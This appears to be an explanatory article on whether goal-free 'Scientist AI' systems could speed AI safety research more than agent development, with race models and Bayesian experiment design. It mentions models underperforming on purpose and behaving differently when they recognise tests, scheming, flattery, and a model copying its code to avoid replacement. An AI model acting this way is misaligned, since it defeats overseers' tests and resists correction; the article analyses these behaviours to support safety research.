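# Using non-agentic AI to speed up safety research more than the development of agents

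## What does it mean to speed up safety research with AI that is not an agent?

AI safety researchers increasingly use AI systems in their work. Some propose using systems that answer questions, make predictions or write proofs, but pursue no goals of their own. The best-known advocate of this approach is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner whose non-profit, LawZero, is trying to build such a system. Advocates hope that a system without goals would be safer to rely on than an AI agent that plans and acts by itself, and that it would speed up safety research more than it speeds up the development of agents.

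In a hypothetical case, a researcher finds that a language model scores badly on a test of hacking skill. The model may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but detect the test and underperform. She describes both explanations to an AI system, along with four experiments she could run, and asks how probable a given result of each experiment would be under each explanation. For three of the experiments, the two probabilities are nearly equal, so she would learn little from running them. For the fourth, the system estimates that the result has a 90% probability if the model lacks the skill and 20% if it is underperforming on purpose. She checks that these estimates make sense, then runs the fourth experiment herself and reads the result.

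A colleague with the same puzzle gives a different system access to the computing cluster and asks it to find out why the score is low. This system plans a series of experiments, writes the code, launches the runs, drops the ones that look broken and delivers a finished report. The colleague has saved perhaps a week, but he has not seen most of the choices behind the report, including which runs to drop.

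### Agents, tools and oracles

The colleague used an agent, meaning an AI system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal over many steps, usually with tools and little human input in between. The researcher used a non-agentic system, which computes an answer, prediction or proof for each query, and which its developers neither build nor train to bring about outcomes in the world. Two narrower terms are common in the literature. An oracle is a non-agentic system that only answers questions, and a tool AI is a non-agentic system whose output a person inspects before deciding whether to use it. An oracle is also a tool AI if a person inspects its answers in this way.

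Agency comes in degrees, though these definitions make it sound like a yes-or-no property. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divided it into three components, each a matter of degree, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) gave LawZero's more recent wording in *The Scientist AI*.

- Affordances "delimit the scope of actions available to a system". All a bathroom scale can do is show a weight. A language model connected to the internet can send emails and run code.
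- Goal-directedness is the capacity to hold preferences about the environment and to favour behaviour that fits them. The test is whether the system prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine passes, because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that has learned only to fit its data does not, although it gains a preference if its developers artificially give one category double weight.
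- Intelligence covers learning, memory and the ability to reason from what one knows.

Separating intelligence, affordances and goals shows what a designer could remove to reduce the risk. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues claimed that an AI system needs all three to threaten human control, so eliminating any one would be enough to mitigate most of that risk. Fornasiere and colleagues were a little more cautious, offering as a "starting point" the claim that removing one component substantially reduces the risk. Researchers want a helper to be intelligent, so LawZero proposes to keep the intelligence, restrict the affordances and leave out the goals as far as possible.

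Other papers define agency differently. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) deliberately leaves out intelligence and measures how rigid a system's preferences are, how far it operates without human oversight, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) raises a more basic objection. Anything with outputs can be described as if it had a goal (a rock can have the "goal" of rolling downhill), so whether something counts as an agent always depends on prior choices, including where to draw the system's boundary.

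The boundary between agentic and non-agentic AI matters in practice because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, a user could turn a non-agentic system into an agent. The user would repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out each answer with other software, and feed back the results. The model would be unchanged, but the whole arrangement would have a goal and a way to act on it. Whether a system is non-agentic therefore depends on both the model and how people run it.

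Today's chat assistants fall between non-agentic AI and agents. Bengio and colleagues hold that a language model trained only to predict human text is not goal-directed, but that developers typically make it so afterwards by training it to follow instructions and produce answers that people rate highly. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* traces flattery and unintended goals to this later training, because it rewards a model for the effects of its answers on the user. An assistant that answers one question and stops has few affordances and possibly some goal-directedness, so it is much closer to the oracle than a coding agent is. A good result from a chat assistant shows that question-answering can be useful, but not that a system without goals would do equally well or be honest.

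### Safety research, capabilities research and the tasks inside them

Safety research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and to check that they do. It includes alignment (giving a system the intended aims and behaviour), interpretability (examining a model's internal workings to find out what it computes) and verification (proving that a program or system meets a stated requirement). Capabilities research aims to make AI systems do more, or do it more cheaply, and includes building better agents.

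There is no clean border between safety research and work that makes AI more useful. In 2022 the main alignment technique at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was training on human feedback to make models follow instructions. This also made the models better products. OpenAI reported that people preferred the output of a model trained this way to that of an ordinary model 100 times larger.

A second distinction, between crisp and fuzzy tasks, applies to both fields and strongly affects what an AI helper can do. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) takes this distinction from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. A crisp task has a clear test of success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer passes. Proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment are crisp tasks. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a research paper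 implies, has no clear test, and competent judges may disagree about the result. Most real tasks fall somewhere between the two.

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, give the example of saying whether a picture contains a bus, which people can judge easily even though the criterion is difficult to write down. They are concerned with fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, and they find two of these at the centre of alignment research.

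Safety researchers have to judge what their measurements mean. They can't safely put a powerful system in a situation where it could do serious harm to see whether it does, so they use substitutes, such as honesty tests or signals from inside the model. Someone then has to judge how much these reveal about what the system would do in that situation. Researchers also have to combine evidence from different experiments. Suppose ten experiments suggest that a new model is not scheming, meaning that it is not covertly and strategically pursuing a goal its developers did not intend. Together the ten are strong evidence if they are independent, but they may be little stronger than one if they all rest on the same assumption, and it is hard to know how much they overlap.

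In the hacking example, running the chosen experiment is mostly crisp. Deciding whether the four experiments were the right ones, or whether the result will hold for next year's model, is fuzzy. Even work that looks crisp contains small fuzzy decisions. Bowkis and colleagues mention automated red teaming, in which an AI system searches for bad behaviour in another model. Someone or something has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret the results. An agent makes those decisions during the run. With a question-answering system, the researcher makes more of them herself, which takes more of her time but gives her a chance to notice a bad one. She may still miss it, because human judgement is unreliable on the hardest of these tasks.

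### Two claims that can fail separately

The case for non-agentic helpers is that a system without goals is safer to rely on than an agent, and that its help speeds up safety research more than it speeds up the development of agents.

The speed-up factor for safety research, a_s, is how many times faster the field progresses with AI help than without it, and a_c is the same factor for capabilities research. The claim that AI speeds up safety research more than capabilities research requires a_s to be greater than a_c, so a figure for a_s alone cannot establish it. For example, if an AI helper lets safety researchers do two years of work in one, then a_s = 2, but if the same helper gives capabilities researchers a_c = 3, it speeds up capabilities research more.

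A completely trustworthy helper could still fail to speed up safety research more than the development of agents. The researcher asked which of four experiments would best separate two explanations. An engineer at an AI company could ask the same system which of four changes to a training method would most improve an agent's performance on long tasks. The questions have the same form, and an honest, well-calibrated answer would be equally useful to both people. Bengio and colleagues themselves foresee helping people to build smarter, even superintelligent, AI more safely as one of the three main uses of their system.

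The opposite failure is also possible. A system could be very good at interpretability and little else, but lean towards reassuring conclusions. Safety researchers would publish faster and capabilities researchers would gain almost nothing, but the published findings would be wrong in a consistent direction. Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar danger with agents. Even without scheming, AI-generated research could contain errors that reviewers miss, and developers could rely on it to release a misaligned system. Part of this argument also applies to non-agentic systems. Removing goals removes a motive to mislead, but a system that has learned from flawed human ratings could still pick up the same flaws.

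Whether a system can be trusted depends on how developers train it and whether outsiders can check its answers. Whether it speeds up safety research more than the development of agents depends on what the two kinds of research involve and who has access to the system. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, gives one reason to doubt that safety research would speed up more. Its author suspects that alignment research may lack tasks on which an AI system could safely learn from real outcomes. If so, a_s could lag behind a_c whatever kind of AI is used.

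### From oracles to LawZero

The idea of a powerful AI that only answers questions is older than the language models that now make it practical. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) defined an "Oracle AI" as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions, and examined ways of controlling it. They concluded that such a system might be safer than an unrestricted one but would remain potentially dangerous. This is partly because the definition restricts what the system can do but leaves open whether it has goals, and an oracle with goals could choose its answers for their effect on its readers. In LawZero's terms, the 2012 oracle has few affordances and an unknown degree of goal-directedness.

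Ten years later, OpenAI made using AI to help with safety research its official plan. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu proposed building and aligning a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than people can. They argued that "narrower" systems with human-level ability in the relevant fields would be enough, and should be easier to align than a general superhuman intelligence. Language models seemed suitable because, out of the box, they "aren't independent agents" and so do not pursue their own goals. They also would not need unrestricted internet access, because many alignment tasks can be written as plain-language questions or coding problems.

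OpenAI trained a model to write critical comments on summaries, and people who read the comments found 50% more flaws on average than people without them. This is a modest, simple example of tool AI, because the model points out possible flaws and a person decides whether they are real.

But the plan went beyond tools. OpenAI expected AI systems to take over more and more of the work, until they could conceive, implement and study new alignment methods while people mostly reviewed the results. A system that does all of that is hard to tell apart from an agent. The phrase "out of the box" is also an important qualification, because the human feedback OpenAI relied on is among the things that, according to Bengio and colleagues, give a language model goals. The plan also rested on the belief that checking alignment research is much easier than producing it, which Bowkis and colleagues now dispute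 for the hardest fuzzy tasks. OpenAI itself acknowledged a limit to how far such models could be trusted, since a model only just good enough to be useful for alignment research might already be too dangerous to use unless someone had aligned it first.

Bengio proposes building AI without goals from the start. In 2025, he and his colleagues presented Scientist AI, a design for a non-agentic system that estimates the probability that statements are true and proposes explanations for its observations. It would not conduct research the way the colleague's agent did. Fornasiere and colleagues write that it neither performs experiments nor has any drive to seek out new ones. Someone else would have to choose the research questions and run the experiments.

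LawZero announced its launch in Montréal on 3 June 2025 (LawZero, 2025). In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio wrote that he was responding to signs of deception and self-preservation in the most advanced models, such as an experiment in which a model due for replacement copied its code into the system that would run its successor. The organisation started with $30 million and more than 15 researchers, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025). BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* later reported 300 million Canadian dollars in new government funding, part of it for an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada.

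Speeding up safety research is only one of LawZero's purposes, and probably not the most urgent. In the short term, it plans to build a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. Bengio and colleagues intend to adapt an existing model for the guardrail and to train a Scientist AI from scratch over a longer period. The full design therefore has no track record as a research assistant.

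The leading laboratories automate research mainly with agents. Bowkis and colleagues call using agents for a growing share of alignment research a leading proposal for aligning superintelligent AI. *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, a late-2026 CBS News interview, describes LawZero's approach as effectively a dissent from the models that Anthropic and OpenAI release. Most of the evidence on how well AI can do research therefore comes from agents, and it applies to non-agentic systems only by analogy.

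## When does speeding up research make AI safer on balance?

Speeding up research makes AI safer on balance if it helps people learn to control a dangerous system before someone builds it. Faster safety research makes little difference if dangerous AI also arrives sooner and the research is still unfinished when it does. The idea of reducing risk by changing the order in which technologies arrive is older than today's AI, and its early examples were nanotechnology and biological weapons.

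### Protective technologies first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002). He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He thought people probably couldn't stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but could still influence how soon it arrives and what arrives before it. In biotechnology, they could promote vaccines, sensors and protective gear, and delay biological weapons for as long as possible. If a development helped attack and defence equally, he considered it neutral for security, or an advantage if it came from a responsible country.

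*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) describes how governments and research funders could reduce a specific risk by considering related technologies together and changing their relative timing. The push for low-emission technologies does this for climate change. The technologies worth advancing may make a risky technology safer, defend people against it or replace it. Anders Sandberg, a co-author, gives carbon capture at fossil-fuel power plants as an example of making a technology safer, in a chapter also called *Differential Technology Development*. LawZero's guardrail would similarly make agents safer, and a Scientist AI could replace an agent in some jobs. A research helper works less directly, by speeding up the people who develop such protections.

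According to Sandbrink and colleagues, the approach only works if people can predict what a technology will do and change how soon it arrives. They find that both are sometimes possible.

In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), Michael Nielsen is less confident that a technology's effects can be anticipated. A missile shield looks protective, for example, but it could make a country more willing to strike first. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence among the technologies worth having early because it could help defend against nanotechnology. Nielsen objects that superintelligence would make the danger from nanotechnology worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. The effects of AI safety research are ambiguous in the same way. For example, OpenAI's work on training with human feedback also improved its products.

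In *Can we survive technology?*, John von Neumann (1955) doubted that anyone could keep useful and harmful technology apart for long. He thought that military secrecy kept a technology separate for perhaps half a decade, and that any division into useful and harmful subjects would probably fade within a decade. Matt Clancy (2024), who quotes von Neumann in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, replies that a few years of separation could be quite valuable if AI is about to transform society. But von Neumann's half-decade was for secrets that governments worked hard to keep, and a technique that safety researchers publish would probably reach capabilities researchers much sooner.

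### A simple model of the race

Suppose that, at today's pace, safety researchers need T_s years to learn how to control some dangerous AI capability, and capabilities researchers need T_c years to build it. AI help divides these times by the speed-up factors a_s and a_c. Safety work finishes first if

T_s / a_s < T_c / a_c

Suppose T_s = 15 years and T_c = 10 years. Without AI help, the capability arrives five years before the safety work is finished. If AI help gives a_s = 3 and a_c = 2, both take five years, so the safety work is finished just as the capability arrives.

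This condition is equivalent to a_s / a_c > T_s / T_c. In this example, the speed-up for safety has to be more than 1.5 times the speed-up for capabilities. With a_s = 2.5 and a_c = 2, AI speeds up safety research more than capabilities research, but safety research still finishes a year late.

Speeding up safety research and agent development equally doesn't change which finishes first. This fits Bostrom's view that such developments are neutral. But it shortens the gap between them. If safety research were on course to finish five years before agent development, doubling the speed of both would cut that lead to two and a half years. The lost time matters if people need it to put the safety findings into practice.

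Some safety work takes the same number of years whatever tools people have. Suppose that controlling the dangerous capability also requires a new inspection agency, with legal powers and trained staff, which takes six calendar years to set up. At today's pace, the agency is ready four years before the capability arrives. If a_c = 2, the capability arrives after five years, so the agency is a year late even though AI help has almost solved the research problem.

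| Speed-up factors | Dangerous capability arrives after | Safety research finishes after | Is the six-year agency ready in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a_s = 1, a_c = 1 | 10 years | 15 years | Yes |
| a_s = 2, a_c = 2 | 5 years | 7.5 years | No |
| a_s = 3, a_c = 2 | 5 years | 5 years | No |
| a_s = 10, a_c = 2 | 5 years | 1.5 years | No |
| a_s = 3, a_c = 1.5 | 6.7 years | 5 years | Yes |

When capabilities research speeds up too, a higher ratio of a_s to a_c does not ensure that everything is ready in time. With a_s = 10 and a_c = 2, safety research speeds up five times as much as capabilities research, but the agency is still late. With a_s = 3 and a_c = 1.5, the ratio is only two, yet everything is ready in time. Whatever the value of a_s, the agency can be ready in time only if a_c is below about 1.67. The table also assumes that work on the agency can begin at once. If its founders had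 to wait for the research results to know what to inspect, the research and the agency together would take eleven years even with a_s = 3, which is longer than capabilities researchers need at today's pace.

Von Neumann gave a reason to expect many tasks like this. He observed that faster transport and communications had mostly led people to do things on a larger scale, rather than in less time, because human reaction times and habits fix most time scales. *"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* distinguishes between wanting a dangerous technology to arrive after a particular protective one and wanting it to arrive later so that norms and governance have time to develop. Raising a_s can help with the order, but it doesn't give norms and governance more years to develop.

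Slowing capabilities research would add years, but it is hard to do. In the historical cases Sandberg reviews, bans tended to work when a technology needed large, visible infrastructure, few people wanted it, or a single authority made the decision. They tended to fail when people could develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, the incentives were strong, or many parties were involved. Advanced AI is a mixed case, because training the largest models takes conspicuous data centres, but demand is strong and many companies and countries are competing. Nielsen thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of imperfect bans, and compares them to house locks, which are worth having even though a determined burglar can get past them. In the example, a one-year delay would be enough for the agency.

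The model also oversimplifies by treating safety as all or nothing. McAleese (2022) assumed instead, in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, that the risk falls steadily as alignment research accumulates. He guessed that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and that each further year of research would lower this by about one percentage point. He called these estimates very uncertain, but they can be combined with the speed-up factors.

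- Without AI help, researchers do ten years of work before the capability arrives, and the risk falls from 50% to 40%.
- With a_s = 3 and a_c = 2, they have only five years but do fifteen years' worth of work, and the risk falls to 35%.
- With equal speed-ups, they do ten years' worth of work and the risk is 40%, the same as without AI help.

On these assumptions, speeding up safety research more than capabilities research (a_s > a_c) reduces the risk, even if safety research is unfinished when the capability arrives. This model is more favourable to AI helpers than the race model, but it leaves out work that takes a fixed number of calendar years.

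McAleese also considered the risk of waiting, since an aligned superintelligence could protect people from other dangers, such as asteroids. But he put the risk from all natural causes at about 0.0001% a year, far below the one percentage point by which a year of alignment research would reduce risk. By his estimate, hurrying would make sense only if other dangers, such as engineered viruses, added more than about one percentage point of risk a year.

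### Soares's argument about serial time

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, thinks much of alignment research is limited by calendar time. In *A note about differential technological development*, he responds to researchers who defend their work by saying that it advances capabilities but advances alignment more. He thinks most such work does more harm than good.

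Soares illustrates this with a toy model in which aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year chunks and done in parallel, so in principle 180 people could finish them in five years. He thinks it more realistic to imagine 1,800 people working for ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years consist of four chunks that people can work on at the same time, but each chunk takes at least 25 years.

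Now suppose that AGI is 26 years away, which leaves just enough time for the serial work. If a project brings AGI forward by two years, there is no longer enough time, even if the same project completes all 900 person-years of parallel work. The project removes nine-tenths of the labour that alignment requires, but the finishing date does not change because the 25-year chunks still take 25 years. In the model above, a_s is therefore 1, so estimates of a_s based on hours saved could be badly misleading.

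Soares thinks that observing how current models behave is mostly parallel work, which many people can do at once, while finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is more serial. He argues that fields such as mathematics and physics often advanced by building on slightly wrong ideas until a new generation learned those ideas young and found better ones. If alignment needs several rounds of this, a few years of intense effort by a large field will not be enough.

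The note is about human researchers, so to apply it to AI helpers we must also assume something about why the serial work takes 25 years. If it takes that long because someone has to solve a long series of problems one after another, a fast AI system could shorten it. For example, if a_c = 2 brings AGI forward from 26 years to 13, the serial work still fits if AI makes it at least 1.92 times faster. If it takes 25 years because a new generation has to grow up and learn the subject, AI tools may hardly help, and the work is more like setting up the inspection agency. Running more copies of an AI system would not help in either case, since that only adds parallel labour.

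A commenter on the note asked whether building AGI also requires serial work. If it does, AI help with the parallel part of capabilities research would not bring AGI much closer. The commenter suspected that Soares thought little serial work remained in capabilities research. If little remains, AI help would shorten T_c a great deal and T_s hardly at all, which is the worst combination for safety.

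Another reader pointed out that all of Soares's examples of serial work came from mathematics and theory. Engineering is easier to do in parallel, as wartime technology programmes show. Someone replied that alignment was not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knew how to solve it even in principle. Once someone has worked out a framework, many engineers could help implement it. So if AI helpers mostly speed up experiments and coding, they will contribute most after the hardest conceptual work. Another commenter noted that people don't always know in advance which problems are serial and may need parallel research to find out.

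In a different reply, a commenter questioned whether alignment needs a complete theory. Researchers might only need methods that work on the next generation of AI, which could then help them align the generation after that, a process the commenter called "alignment escape velocity". It replaces a single race with a series of shorter ones, and winning each race could raise a_s for the next. But researchers would have to win every time, and the commenter thought that in practice this would probably require an agreement not to build AI more powerful than people know how to align. Any testing or institution-building that takes a fixed amount of time would also have to fit into each race.

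### If capabilities will speed up anyway

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thinks AI help can be worth having even if it doesn't favour alignment. In an online debate, a sceptic asked him whether an AI helper would need to be more useful for alignment than for building something dangerous. He answered that his position did not depend on this. He expected AI to be able to automate both his own job and those of capabilities researchers. If AI speeds up all technology, he thinks it is reasonable to aim for protective work to keep pace with dangerous work.

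Whether this is right depends on the alternative. Suppose capabilities researchers will get a_c = 2 whatever safety researchers do, so the dangerous capability arrives after five years. Safety research then finishes ten years late without AI help, and two and a half years late with a_s = 2. On McAleese's figures, the same help lowers the risk from 45% to 40%. So safety researchers should want the help, even though it gives them no advantage over capabilities researchers. But if they could choose between speeding up both fields equally and speeding up neither, speeding up both would bring no gain on McAleese's figures, and they would lose the inspection agency.

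Much of the disagreement between Soares and Christiano is therefore about whether a_c is fixed. Soares objects to people choosing to do work that raises it, whereas Christiano was discussing what to do when it is already rising. For non-agentic helpers, Christiano's starting point is probably more accurate, because the leading laboratories already use agents to speed up their research. The harm attributed to a non-agentic helper should include only what it adds to a_c beyond what those agents already add, which depends on how much of its benefit goes to agent development.

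Christiano has also argued that safety research in general adds little to capabilities progress. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, an essay that disagrees with him, quotes his reasons: safety researchers are a small share of the field, they are not trying to speed up capabilities, and returns diminish when many people work on the same thing at once. He also thought that others would have developed training on human feedback anyway, and that this became more certain as the technique grew more valuable.

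The essay replies that obvious ideas can go unused for years. For a few years, only a small circle of people knew about chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Then it became widely known, and laboratories began training models to do it. The essay also claims that a small early advance compounds, so that dangerous AI arrives much earlier.

A commenter showed that compounding alone does not have this effect. If capabilities C grow in proportion to their current level (dC/dt = kC), a discovery that doubles C brings the deadline forward by exactly one doubling time, which is how long the field would have needed to make the same progress without it. The same is true of any model in which the speed of progress depends only on the current level of capabilities. For an early discovery to have a larger effect, it has to change something else, for example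 by attracting investment that would otherwise have come later. That seems quite possible, since according to the essay there was little market pressure on AI researchers before ChatGPT.

Christiano also argues that if researchers leave useful techniques unused, people will underestimate what AI can do, and progress will be more abrupt when someone adopts them. To show when this argument works, another commenter imagined a button that makes half of the remaining capabilities research happen immediately, then stops capabilities progress until the field would have caught up. The button would leave the deadline unchanged but give safety researchers more time to study the more advanced models. In reality, nobody can guarantee the pause, and impressive new models tend to attract more money. The commenter concluded that leaving the techniques unused is usually more prudent.

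The essay's warning that many small contributions add up is a better point. Suppose a_s and a_c are both 2, and one project raises a_s by 0.1 and a_c by 0.05. Safety research finishes about four months sooner and the dangerous capability arrives about six weeks sooner, which looks like a good trade. If twenty groups do the same, a_s rises to 4 and a_c to 3. The trade still looks good because safety research is only five months late instead of two and a half years, but the capability now arrives after three years and four months. A safety measure that takes four calendar years to set up would then be too late, though it would have been ready in time if only one group had gone ahead.

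## How could an AI without goals do scientific research?

An AI helper can raise a_s only if it does some of the work that safety researchers now do. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that a system without goals can generate theories and design experiments by estimating probabilities, and that people can do the rest. They argued this even though research seems to require goals, since a scientist wants to find something out, plans how to do it and may keep trying for years.

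### The research cycle

They describe research with a Scientist AI as a cycle:

1. People supply the data they have so far.
2. The system assigns probabilities to competing theories that could explain the data.
3. An experiment generator proposes experiments that would help to tell the theories apart.
4. People run or simulate the experiments.
5. The results join the data, and the cycle starts again.

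The probability of a theory given the data is called its posterior probability. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to two quantities multiplied together:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

The first quantity, the prior, is how probable the theory was before anyone saw the data. Scientist AI's prior favours simple theories. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior, so a theory that is ten bits longer than a rival starts 1,024 times less probable. The second quantity, the likelihood, is how strongly the theory predicted the data. The system keeps many theories, each with its own probability, rather than committing to the best one.

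Because computing power is limited, the system also favours theories that take little computation to use. Bengio and colleagues say this is why scientists need chemistry as well as quantum physics, which is more general but takes far too much computation to apply to large molecules. Similarly, the billions of numbers inside a language model in principle explain everything it does, but a safety researcher needs a theory she can use, such as "this model refuses when it recognises a test".

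### How informative is an experiment?

Suppose a language model refuses 95% of the harmful requests in a standard safety test. One theory is that the model has learned to value avoiding harm. Another is that it recognises the test and would behave differently elsewhere. If a researcher gives each theory a probability of 50%, her uncertainty is one bit, the same as for a coin toss.

The expected information gain of an experiment is her uncertainty now, minus the average uncertainty she will have after seeing the result:

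Gain(e) = H(T) − Σ P(y | e) × H(T | y, e)

Here T stands for the theories, e for the experiment and y for a possible result. H is the uncertainty in bits. For two theories with probabilities p and 1 − p, H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

If she repeats the test with another request, both theories predict a 95% chance of refusal, so she will still give each theory a 50% probability whatever the model does. The expected information gain is 0 bits, however often she repeats the test.

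Alternatively, she could disguise a harmful request as routine work. She estimates that the model has a 90% chance of refusing if it holds the value, but only a 30% chance if it has been relying on recognising tests.

- The overall probability of a refusal is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.
- If the model refuses, the probability that it holds the value rises to 0.45 / 0.6 = 75%, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty.
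- If the model complies, that probability falls to 0.05 / 0.4 = 12.5%, which leaves 0.54 bits.
- The average remaining uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.54 = 0.70 bits, so the expected gain is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30 bits.

The disguised test is the better experiment, but one result won't settle whether the model holds the value. If the model refuses, a second disguised request would provide about 0.24 bits of information on average, and another refusal would raise the probability from 75% to 90%. These figures assume that the two disguises don't share a flaw.

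The calculation also depends heavily on the 30% estimate. Suppose the model recognizes most disguised tests, and would refuse 80% of the time even if it were only reacting to tests. Then the expected gain is about 0.014 bits, roughly a twentieth of what she thought. After a refusal, she should be only 53% confident, but she would be 75% confident.

Leaving out a theory can mislead her just as badly. Perhaps the model refuses by reflex when a request contains certain words, which the disguised request still does, and it neither holds the value nor recognises tests. If this theory predicts a 95% chance of refusal and all three theories start out equally probable, a refusal leaves the value theory at 42%, slightly behind the reflex theory at 44%.

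Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their system could miss good theories because it can't search every possible theory. As a partial remedy, they suggest giving it all the theories that human scientists have already proposed. This would help less in AI safety than in chemistry, because AI safety is a young field and many of the right theories may not have been proposed yet.

The arithmetic is easy to do by hand. An AI would be useful for the harder work of coming up with theories and estimating how probable each result is under each theory. Both tasks depend mostly on judgement, and the formula makes the researcher's judgements explicit but doesn't make them correct.

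### Searching through many possible experiments

There are too many ways to disguise a harmful request for a researcher to compare all the possible experiments by hand. Bengio and colleagues propose searching them with a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, a neural network that developers train to build objects step by step and to produce high-scoring objects more often than low-scoring ones. Here, the object is an experiment and the score is its expected information gain. The network might first choose a task for the model, then a setting, and then the wording of the request.

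If three tests had expected gains of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 bits, a generator that sampled in proportion to the gain would propose them one-half, one-third and one-sixth of the time, while an ordinary optimiser would always propose the first. Variety is useful because the estimated gains contain errors and the researcher may prefer a slightly less informative test that is much cheaper.

GFlowNets could also find the theories. The system can score any one theory by multiplying its prior by its likelihood, but turning that score into a probability means dividing by the total for all possible theories, which nobody can calculate. A GFlowNet needs only the relative scores. It can still miss a good theory that is very different from anything it has tried.

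Calculating the exact gain of every candidate experiment would be slow, so the 2025 design includes another neural network to estimate it. This network is trained on simulated data. The system draws a candidate experiment, then a theory, then a result that the theory makes likely. It then takes the logarithm of the ratio of the result's probability under that theory to its probability across all theories.

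In the disguised test, suppose the simulation draws the theory that the model is reacting to tests, and the result that the model complies. That theory gives compliance a probability of 70%, against 40% overall, so the training value is log₂(0.7 / 0.4) = 0.81. If the simulation instead draws the value theory and the model complies, the training value is log₂(0.1 / 0.4) = −2. Over many draws, the values average 0.30 bits, the same answer as before. Once the network has learned to predict these averages, it can score new experiments quickly, and the generator can learn from the scores.

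All of this training happens inside the computer. When a person later runs an experiment, the result becomes more data to explain, and the generator gets no reward for it. This is the main difference from an agent that learns by running experiments and receiving rewards, since such an agent could learn to influence the results.

An experiment can be very informative but too dangerous or unethical to run. For example, giving a model real access to a power grid would reveal a lot about its values. Bengio and colleagues therefore want a guardrail to screen out dangerous or unethical proposals. They also want to rule out experiments that tamper with the source of the information, such as one that alters the system's own code.

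The formula has no term for importance. A test may give a full bit of information about something nobody needs to know, so people still have to decide which theories are worth distinguishing.

Parts of the approach have been useful elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues point to protein folding, where non-agentic AI that predicts proteins' shapes has sped up biology. Experimenters can check those predictions by measuring the proteins, but nobody can yet check directly whether a model holds a value. Bengio and colleagues have also used GFlowNets for automated red teaming, which is closer to safety research, though a model's bad behaviour is easier to verify than an explanation of it.

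### Separating claims from facts

The research cycle needs probabilities that statements are true. An ordinary language model is trained on what people write, so it gives probabilities for what someone would say next. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline meant to produce probabilities that statements are true instead.

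The process starts with contextualization, which rewrites the training data so that every record is either a factual observation or a claim by someone. Suppose a paper states that method M stops language models from deceiving users. The pipeline would record who made this claim, where and when, but would not record as fact that M stops deception. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements count as factual, and everything else is a claim by default. The output of the paper's test script could be recorded as a fact, while the authors' interpretation of it would remain a claim.

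Bengio's system should look for the best explanation of everything it has seen, so it should not accept a claim just because many people repeat it. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he gave the example of many people saying that the Earth is flat. The best explanation is that they share a false belief. Similarly, if five safety papers praise method M after using the same faulty test, the fault could explain the praise in all five.

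The Predictor is a neural network that estimates the probability that a statement is true given some context. It works with the Explainer, which proposes unobserved statements that might account for the system's observations. If the data includes someone's claim that M stops deception, the Explainer must include "M stops deception" among its candidates. It could add that the test was too easy, or that failed runs went unreported. The Predictor then estimates the probability of each candidate.

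The Predictor can answer a question directly, or it can average over the Explainer's suggestions. For example, to estimate whether the model will refuse the disguised request, it could consider whether the model has been reacting to tests:

P(refuses) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.6

Realistic questions involve too many unobserved statements for the system to add up every combination, so it samples a few small sets and averages the answers. It can also show the user the statements it relied on. For a mathematical question, these might form a sketch of a proof, which could justify more confidence than the network's immediate guess.

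The Predictor could still fail to learn the difference between "M works" and "an expert would say that M works". Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn the difference because one fact can explain many claims, made by different people across languages and times, more compactly than treating each claim separately. They call this an assumption and suggest ways to test it, such as asking the Predictor about the same statement in both forms, or checking that it gives the same answer when a statement is paraphrased or translated.

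Safety research would be a demanding test, because verified facts are scarce for some of its most important questions. The 2026 paper lists agents' intentions and beliefs among the things that nobody can observe, so one can only infer their probability. Whether a model holds a value seems to belong on that list. An honest Predictor might therefore keep its estimate close to 50% for a long time. The researcher could still use its estimates to choose the next experiment, but she might never learn from them which theory is true.

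A scaffold is code around the Predictor that selects the Predictor's queries and determines how to use the answers. A research scaffold could query the Predictor for the probabilities in the disguised-test example, calculate the expected gain and show the researcher a ranked list of experiments. It would also check each answer with a guardrail before releasing it.

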